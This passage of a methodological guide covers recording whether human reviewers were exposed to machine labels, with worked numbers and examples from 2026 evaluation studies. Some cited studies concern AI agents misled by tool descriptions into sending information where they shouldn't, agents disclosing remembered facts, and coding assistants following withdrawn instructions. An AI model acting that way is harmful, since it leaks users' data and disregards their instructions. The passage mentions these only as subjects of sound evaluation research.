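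Ten submissions are also very few. The 95% confidence interval for six out of ten runs from about 26% to 88%. If the revealed items were no harder than the rest and seeing the answer had no effect, four or more misses in ten would still happen about 5% of the time.

The answer menu is another possible explanation. The usual shortlist of four labels left out the intended one in nine of the 125 submissions, and only one submission used the full menu. A reviewer who finds no good option has a reason to look up the intended answer, but may then be unable to select it. This could explain all four misses among the ten revealed items. If it does, every reviewer who saw the intended label and had it on the menu chose it.

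The published totals suggest that these gaps in the shortlist had a large effect. For scenes, the default shortlist always included the intended label, so the nine omissions must have been among the 83 other submissions. Reviewers missed the intended label on only 11 of those 83, and in at least eight of those 11 cases they could not have selected it. The form let reviewers answer that no label was suitable, but nobody chose that answer. In at least five of the cases where the intended label was missing, the reviewer picked another label from the shortlist.

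The project evidently recorded which submissions followed a reveal and which had shortlists that lacked the intended label, since it reports a percentage for each. Publishing how many submissions meet both conditions would test the menu explanation. Testing whether the reveal changed anyone's mind would have required a staged reveal. Comments might have helped, but they were optional and no reviewer left one.

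The project also added Chinese translations of the labels and definitions to the interface after the first four submissions, but didn't record which version each reviewer used. Submission times could probably identify those four, although a reviewer who still had the old page open might have submitted from it later. Four submissions out of 125 can't matter much, but a team that changed its instructions halfway through without recording versions couldn't tell the effect of the change from a difference between early and late items.

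*GEB-Bench* describes this as an assisted review, and it scores models against the original labels rather than the reviewers' answers. If it had not published the exposure figures, readers would have seen only the overall agreement of 84%.

### Recording exposure for a whole study, batch or session

Under the medical guideline STARD, researchers should report whether the people reading the new test knew the reference result, and whether the people setting the reference diagnosis knew the new test's result. They should also report whether each group had other clinical information about the patient. When reviewers check an automatic judge, the judge corresponds to the new test and the reviewers set the reference, so the second question becomes whether the reviewers had seen the judge's verdicts.

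A single answer for the whole study works if every reviewer had the same information. In *GEB-Bench*, reviewers saw the intended label for ten submissions but not for the other 115, so a single answer would be wrong for some submissions. A team that records exposure for each label can report both counts.

*What the Middleman Delivers* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes its reviews batch by batch. The study tested whether 20 services that resell access to leading AI models give customers answers of the same quality as the official services. Claude Opus 5.5 labeled the free-form answers first. The sheets for manual review hid that label, the reseller, the model, and whether the answer came from an official service. For the original collection, one review workflow was fully manual and the other was model-assisted. For later collections, both were fully manual.

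Readers learn much more from this than they would from a single statement about the whole study. But when an identical answer to the same question appeared again, Wu and colleagues reused the label that reviewers had already settled on. This saves work and keeps the scoring consistent, but it can also carry exposure from one batch to another. If the first label came from a model-assisted review, a copy of it in a later batch is no more blind than the original, even if people did all the new labelling by hand.

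Each copied label should therefore link to the judgment it came from. The link also keeps a team from counting copies as new evidence. If one person's label is applied to 60 identical answers, it still represents one decision, and a mistake in it affects all 60.

Liu (2026), in *Audience-Bound Persistent Memory*, recorded exposure for individual judging sessions. The study concerns AI agents that remember facts from one conversation and might disclose them in another. AI systems judged the agents' answers, but human reviewers raise the same record-keeping problems. Before judging real answers, the first session matched the expected label on all 18 test cases. It had already seen the answer key, so Liu describes the result as non-blinded. Without that note, the perfect score would look like strong evidence that the session could judge well.

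Liu also states that no judge saw "keys or prior labels". That seems to contradict the account of the first session, unless Liu means only keys for the real answers or only later sessions. An entry naming exactly what the judge saw, such as "key to the 18 test cases", would have removed the ambiguity.

Some of Liu's other habits would suit human reviews too:

- When information about a judgment was unavailable, such as the exact version of the model that made it, the record gives it as unknown.
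- Liu warns that the timestamps show when a session created a file, not when it was deliberating. The same is true of the 10:14 in the engineer's record.
- In an earlier check, an author's ten judgments matched the existing ones every time. Liu notes that nobody had established whether repeated cases were concealed, which weakens the perfect match.

Liu reports less about how often exposure went wrong. In a final pass, 107 answers received a fresh judgment for reasons that included invalid exposure, malformed output and uncertainty. Liu gives only the total, so readers can't tell how many involved exposure.

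Exposure records need an "unknown" status alongside "blind" and "exposed". If a team treats every label without an exposure entry as blind, then the worse its records are, the more blind labels it will appear to have.

### Keeping the first label

When a reviewer changes a label, the team should add the new label and keep the old one. Append-only storage can enforce this because it accepts new entries but blocks edits to existing ones. In the engineer's record, overwriting "broken" with "sound" would hide her original view and the fact that she changed it after talking to a colleague. The new entry should also give the reason for the change and list anything else the reviewer had seen by then.

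This applies to adjudicated labels as well. In *Dead Text or Binding Clause?*, Zhu (2026) tested a program that detects when a coding assistant keeps following an instruction the user has withdrawn. The author and an outside annotator labelled outputs without seeing the program's verdicts. They set the rule for settling disagreements before they started.

In a check of 182 outputs, the program's precision was 95.1% against the human labels. Zhu then examined the disagreements and concluded that the human label was wrong every time, which raised precision to 100%. Because Zhu published both figures, readers can see that the increase depends on these later decisions and can allow for the bias that comes from rechecking only disagreements.

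Fixing the rule in advance prevents a team from choosing one after seeing which result it would favour. The adjudicator who applies the rule to each case may still do so generously. A record of what the adjudicator saw, and in what order, helps readers judge how likely that is.

### What a log can prove

Software can log what the server sent to a reviewer's account, when it sent it, and when the reviewer locked a label. Only the reviewer can report what they remembered, heard from a colleague or saw on another website. The exposure record should show which of these two sources each entry came from, as "none, according to the reviewer" does in the example.

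A page's log is incomplete evidence of what the engineer saw. It can record that the server sent the pre-check result at 10:09, but not whether she read it or was the person at the keyboard. If the log has no such entry, she may still have seen the result in a team chat. If the page loads the result in advance and hides it behind a button, a log of button presses will miss anyone who finds it another way, so it's safer to log everything the server sends.

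Reviewers can fill some of these gaps, but they may forget what they saw or be reluctant to admit it. An evaluator can ask a specific question as soon as the reviewer locks a label: "Before choosing, did you know how any model did on this task, or what anyone else thought of it?" A general statement at the end of the project that the reviewer worked blind is much weaker evidence, because by then the reviewer may not remember which tasks came up in conversation.

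In *Labels Are Not Endpoints*, Ahmed and Abbas (2026) re-examined their earlier experiment, which tested whether misleading tool descriptions could make AI agents send information where they shouldn't. Two reviewers classified the agents' behaviour on 96 requests without seeing whether the description was misleading, which model was involved, or how the automatic graders had classified the behaviour. They agreed on all 96.

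The project hashed the review records. A hash is a short code calculated from a file's contents, and it changes if even one character of the file changes. An outsider who holds a dated copy of the hash can detect any later change to the file. If only the researchers hold the hash, they could alter the file and calculate a new one. In either case, the hash can't show that the two reviewers worked separately, or that they hadn't seen the hidden information before they filled in the file.

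Ahmed and Abbas say that the reviewers' identities, their independence from each other, the blinding and the absence of AI help all rest on the authors' own statements, and the records are private. They add that this was not an independent third-party study.

The labels provide a little more evidence. On four of the 96 requests, both reviewers gave the same classification and it differed from that of the project's corrected automatic grader, which wouldn't have happened if they had simply copied the grader. But two people who discussed their answers could also agree on all 96, so the labels can't establish that the reviewers worked independently of each other.

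Researchers can prove that exposure changed a label when the grader is a program. The original automatic grader in this project used information it shouldn't have used, namely whether the tool description was misleading. It could label an agent's behaviour a successful attack only if the description was misleading, so identical behaviour could receive different labels. Ahmed and Abbas reran the grader on the same behaviour, removing only that information, and 31 of its "successful attack" labels changed.

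A team can't run the same test on a person. An engineer who has read a pre-check result can't redo the task as if she hadn't, and a new reviewer who hasn't seen the result would also bring different judgment. If the team didn't record at the time what the engineer saw, it may never find out whether her label was blind.

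## Which labels are left out of the independent consensus, and what does that cost?

Exposed labels don't count towards an independent consensus. Usually a team has to drop only those labels, but sometimes it has to drop the whole item or most of one reviewer's work. Each exclusion reduces the amount of data and can also bias the result, because reviewers tend to look things up on the items they find hardest.

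### Dropping a label, an item or a reviewer

Suppose three engineers label 200 coding tasks as broken or sound, and an automated pre-check has labelled the same tasks. The first engineer saw the pre-check's result before labelling 60 of the tasks. The second saw it before labelling 20 of those 60, and the third never saw it. That leaves 140 tasks with three blind labels, 40 with two and 20 with one.

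The team requires at least two labels per task, because one label isn't a consensus, and 180 tasks meet this requirement. If the two blind labels on a task disagree, a new blind engineer decides. The new engineer can skip tasks on which the first two agree, because a third vote couldn't change the majority.

The pre-check's label matches the consensus on 153 of the 180 tasks, or 85.0%. It matches on 126 of the 140 tasks with three blind labels and on 27 of the 40 with two. Other rules give different results from the same labels:

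| Rule | Original labels used | Tasks with a consensus | Pre-check matches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drop the 80 exposed labels | 500 | 180 | 153 (85.0%) |
| Drop every task with an exposed label | 420 | 140 | 126 (90.0%) |
| Drop the first engineer, and the second's 20 exposed labels | 360 | 180 | Depends on how new engineers settle the ties |
| Drop both engineers who saw results | 200 | 0 | None |

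Dropping only the exposed label is the best choice when the exposure was limited to one task and the record shows which labels it affected. The other engineers' labels on that task are unaffected. Dropping all 60 tasks would discard 100 blind labels along with the 80 exposed ones.

A team has to drop the whole item if every reviewer was exposed, for example because the task description mentioned that all models had failed, or because the reviewers discussed the task before voting. This applied to every item in *Documenting Trofinetide Treatment Phenotypes in Rett Syndrome with a Dual-LLM Consensus Pipeline* (2026). Palacios, Qi and colleagues tested whether a language model could find drug side effects in the clinical notes of patients with Rett syndrome, a rare developmental disorder. Two nurses and two neurologists together decided each of the reference labels for 183 combinations of patient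 and time period.

The study therefore has four experts but only one label per item, and Palacios and colleagues acknowledge that they can't calculate agreement between the clinicians. No exclusion rule can recover the four separate opinions. The model's labels differed from the clinicians' on 29 items, and the paper attributes 14 of these to different views of how serious diarrhea had to be before it counted. Separate labels would have shown whether the clinicians also disagreed with one another about that threshold.

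Some statistics also require a team to drop items. The usual form of Fleiss' kappa needs the same number of labels on every item, so it could use only 140 of the coding tasks, while Krippendorff's alpha could use 180.

In *Evaluating Aviation Safety Knowledge Extraction with SmolLM2*, Nanyonga, Yilmaz and colleagues (2026) had three reviewers mark hazards, human errors and other safety concepts in 300 accident narratives, but calculated agreement on only 232. They excluded the other 68 because of problems with the submissions, not because of exposure. In 57 of them, the third reviewer's submission had the wrong case number. Ten more had several submitted versions, and one had an invalid submission. The other two reviewers' labels for the 57 narratives were presumably still usable, so the team could have reported how often those two agreed. That would also have shown whether the excluded narratives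 were unusually hard.

### When knowledge carries over

If what a reviewer learned about one item helps her label others, the team should drop those later labels as well as the exposed one. Suppose the first engineer reads in the pre-check's analysis that the tests for task 17 require a function name that isn't in the request. Other tasks from the same code repository may have the same fault, and she now knows to look for it. The team should drop her later labels on tasks from that repository. If she saw the pre-check's results for all 200 tasks, it should drop everything she labelled afterwards.

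In both cases, the team can keep the labels she locked before the exposure. It has to drop all her labels only if it can't establish which ones she locked before then.

A team can look for carry-over by comparing the exposed reviewer's labels with her colleagues' labels on the same tasks. If her agreement with the pre-check rises from 70% before the exposure to 85% afterwards, while her colleagues' agreement stays at 70%, she has probably picked up the pre-check's standard. But a small study could easily miss such a change, so not finding one is a poor reason to keep her labels.

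Dropping a reviewer also changes who decides. If the first engineer is the strictest of the three, removing her makes the consensus more lenient, so fewer tasks will be called broken for reasons unrelated to the pre-check.

*Before You Continue* (2026) tests whether AI assistants notice when a user's plan breaks a time limit, such as drinking too soon before sedation. AI judges labelled the assistants' replies, and one person audited those labels. The consensus labels from that person's calibration round were identical to the judge's, so the annotator may have learned the judge's standard before the audit began. Excluding the annotator would have left no human labels, so the paper keeps them and treats the calibration as evidence that they fit the written rules, not that they were independent of the judge.

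A team may also need to separate whole stages of a review. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) studied whether AI judges notice when a clinical note leaves out something important. A physician co-author checked 70 items in one sitting with six stages, three of them blinded. A single agreement rate for all 70 would mix blinded and unblinded labels. When one person does both kinds of stage, the blinded ones should come first, unless the stages use unrelated material.

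Fox and colleagues also asked a clinician outside the study to grade the severity of errors in clinical notes. This clinician matched the existing grade on nine of 12 errors (75%) and was one grade away on the other three. The physician author matched the existing grade on 16 of 20 (80%). Publishing the two counts separately lets readers leave out the author's grades. Because the two graded different errors, the small difference between their rates doesn't show that the author was more inclined to agree.

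### A locked label stays

When a reviewer changes a label after exposure, the first label is still blind, so the team should use it and ignore the revision.

Dropping a label that the reviewer changed after seeing the machine's labels inflates agreement almost as much as counting the revision. Suppose a reviewer locks 100 labels, of which 80 match the machine's. After seeing the machine's labels, she changes 12 of the other 20 to match. Counting her revised labels raises agreement from 80% to 92%. Dropping those 12 labels raises it to 80 of 88, or 91%, because all 12 originally disagreed with the machine's.

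Some revisions correct real slips, such as a click on the wrong button. But slips that match the machine's label stay uncorrected, as happens whenever reviewers recheck only disagreements. Teams can avoid this by letting reviewers check their answers before they see the machine's label.

In the audit for *Before You Continue*, the annotator committed each label, then saw the recorded one and clicked to agree or disagree with it. The paper leaves these clicks out of its statistics. On 75 of 360 items (21%), the click contradicted the label the annotator had just committed. The paper doesn't report how many of the 75 clicks agreed with a different label and how many disagreed with a matching one. If all 75 agreed with a different label, counting the clicks would have raised agreement by 21 points. *RITE* also relies mainly on the locked labels.

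The same reasoning applies when reviewers approve a final version together. The three aviation reviewers confirmed the final annotations for all 300 narratives, but Nanyonga and colleagues didn't count these confirmations as independent observations. Before any discussion, the three had agreed on whether a narrative mentioned an environmental factor, such as bad weather, in 138 of the 232 usable cases (59%). Filling in the missing 68 with the final approvals would have raised agreement to 206 of 300 (69%), and using the approvals for every narrative would have raised it to 100%.

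The aviation team also had reviewers decide which of the model's extracted concepts matched the reference. The records mixed old decisions, reused ones and final corrections, and the team couldn't show that reviewers made all of them before discussion, so it reported no agreement figure. That is the right choice when labels may not be independent, but it leaves readers without any measure of how consistent the decisions were.

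### Choosing the rule before seeing the results

The first two rules in the coding example are both easy to defend, but one gives 85.0% and the other 90.0%. A team that calculates both can persuade itself that the more flattering rule is also the more rigorous, since dropping every affected task sounds stricter. Choosing the rule before anyone has seen the results prevents this.

The written rule should define exposure and specify how many blind labels an item needs, how to treat labels with unknown status, and how to settle ties. The method for settling ties can affect results more than it seems to. For the clinical notes, two AI models graded how serious it would be to lose each fact, and they disagreed on 93 of 613 facts. Fox and colleagues took the lower grade each time. A fixed rule like this is easy to apply and leaves no room for favouritism, but it lowers the grades overall. Calling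 every tied coding task "sound" would similarly reduce the number of tasks counted as broken.

Once the team has a rule for excluding labels, a program can apply it using only the exposure log. Without seeing the labels, whoever runs the program can't tell which result each exclusion favours.

Teams will still meet problems that their rule didn't anticipate, and sometimes these affect blind labels too. Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi (2026), in *Who Counts as Exposed?*, built an index of how far AI can speed up the tasks in different jobs. During development, they asked three AI judges and four people to choose between the index's label and an older benchmark's label on tasks where the two differed. The judges and annotators didn't know which label came from which system, but Mouchel and colleagues still decided not to use the outcomes as evidence, for three reasons:

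- They had chosen tasks that would be easy for general annotators, and cases where their own label had a visible advantage.
- The label shown for the older benchmark was a rounded average over occupations, which correlated at only 0.63 with the benchmark's actual labels for the tasks.
- The AI judges used the same rubric as the models behind the index, so they might prefer its labels even if those labels were wrong.

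The team describes the exercises because it had run them, but doesn't publish the outcomes. Leaving them out is unlikely to have made the team's index look better, because the choice of tasks favoured that index. This makes the exclusion much less worrying, even though it came after the work was done, when a team could drop results it doesn't like.

As a result, the paper has no human evidence on which labels are better. Mouchel and colleagues describe a comparison that could supply it, using a random sample of the disputed tasks, the benchmark's actual labels, and annotators with experience in the relevant occupations.

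### When the missing items are harder

In the coding example, 20 of the 200 tasks have no independent consensus. If the pre-check does as well on them as on the rest, leaving them out does no harm. If it does worse, the published rate is too high by

share of items missing × (rate on kept items − rate on missing items).

If the pre-check matched a blind consensus on only ten of the 20, its match rate on all 200 tasks would be 163/200 = 81.5%. The reported 85.0% would then be 0.10 × (85 − 50) = 3.5 points too high.

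One reason to expect this is that the engineers probably opened the pre-check when they were stuck. The pre-check matched the consensus on 90% of the tasks where no engineer had opened it, but on only 67.5% of those where one had. Two engineers had opened it on each of the 20 missing tasks.

The third engineer labelled all 200 tasks blind, so her labels can help show whether the 20 tasks left out differ from the 180 kept. If her labels match the pre-check's on 80% of the kept tasks but on only nine of the other 20, the two groups probably differ. A single blind label isn't a consensus, but it is worth keeping for this check. The lower agreement wouldn't show that the pre-check was less accurate on the 20 tasks, because she may have made more mistakes on them too.

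The size of the bias depends on how much data is missing and how much it differs from the rest. *Before You Continue* leaves 21 of its 3,418 inputs out of the main results for all 13 models because some models refused to answer them. When the user's plan broke a time limit, the models noticed in 30.5% of responses to the remaining inputs but in only 11 of 65 responses (17%) to the excluded ones, counting refusals as failures to notice. Those 65 are 0.6% of all responses to plans that broke a time limit, so including them lowers the rate only to 30.4%.

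Even a necessary exclusion can change what an evaluation measures. Fox and colleagues built their test by deleting a known fact from a clinical note, then had a panel of AI models check the result. The panel rejected 55 of 126 attempts to remove every trace of a fact, mostly because the fact remained somewhere else or the note no longer read naturally. Keeping those notes would have tested judges against wrong answers. But the notes that passed probably over-represent facts that the original mentioned only once, while about half of the critical facts in real notes appeared more than once. Fox and colleagues therefore also included notes in which part of the fact remains, and labelled each note by how much was left.

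Other exclusions have little to do with difficulty. For 17 symptoms other than diarrhea, the Rett clinicians checked 102 of the model's decisions and agreed with 92 (90.2%). After the team corrected the patients' treatment dates, 44 of the 102 fell outside the periods under study. The clinicians had agreed with 53 of the 58 decisions inside those periods (91.4%), and therefore with 39 of the 44 outside them (88.6%). The exclusion also removed equal numbers of positive and negative decisions. Palacios and colleagues publish both the 90.2% and the 91.4%, so readers can see that the exclusion barely changed the agreement rate. Neither figure comes from blind labels, because the clinicians were judging decisions the model had already made.

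### Filling the gap

New blind reviewers are the best remedy, because only they can supply the missing information. Each of the 20 coding tasks needs one new blind label, and a second if the new label disagrees with the existing blind one. That makes 20 to 40 new labels, compared with the 600 the team already has. The team should mix these tasks with others so that the new reviewers don't know which are the problem cases. Labels that settle ties should stay out of any agreement statistic, because reviewers give them only on tasks where two colleagues have already disagreed.

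If the team can't get new labels, it can give more weight to the kept tasks that most resemble the missing ones. At least one engineer opened the pre-check on 60 tasks, and 40 of those still have a consensus. Counting each of the 40 as 60/40 = 1.5 tasks gives

(126 + 1.5 × 27) / 200 = 83.3%.

This assumes that the 20 tasks on which two engineers opened the pre-check are like the 40 on which only one did. If two engineers needed help because those tasks were even harder, 83.3% is still too high. Weighting by another sign of difficulty, such as task length, has the same limitation because it corrects only for differences the team has measured.

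Calculating bounds avoids this assumption. If the pre-check were wrong on all 20 missing tasks, its rate would be 153/200 = 76.5%, and if it were right on all of them, 173/200 = 86.5%. The missing tasks could therefore lower the published 85.0% by up to 8.5 percentage points but raise it by at most 1.5. Dropping all 60 affected tasks would widen the bounds to 63.0% and 93.0%, which is another reason to drop labels instead of tasks when possible.

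For the aviation narratives, the same calculation gives a three-way agreement on environmental factors of between 46% and 69%. The team would have got the upper figure by treating the final approvals of the missing 68 as independent labels.

These bounds cover only the uncertainty from the missing items. They are not a confidence interval, because they leave out the chance that another sample of 200 tasks would give a different result. For 153 matches out of 180, sampling alone gives a 95% confidence interval of about 79% to 90%.

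A team can also publish the result with and without the exposed labels, but both figures can be too high, so a small difference between them doesn't show that exposure and exclusion had little effect. Suppose the pre-check matches the majority on 174 of the 200 tasks (87.0%) with all 600 labels, and on 85.0% without the exposed ones. The first figure can be too high because the exposed labels lean towards the pre-check, and the second because the exclusion removes the tasks on which the pre-check does worst. If the true rate is 81.5%, the figures are 5.5 and 3.5 percentage points too high, although they differ by only 2.0 points.

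The 87.0% is higher than the upper bound of 86.5%, which the pre-check would reach if it were right on every missing task. The exposed labels must therefore have changed the result on some of the 40 tasks with two blind labels, by breaking ties in the pre-check's favour where the new blind engineer had decided against it.
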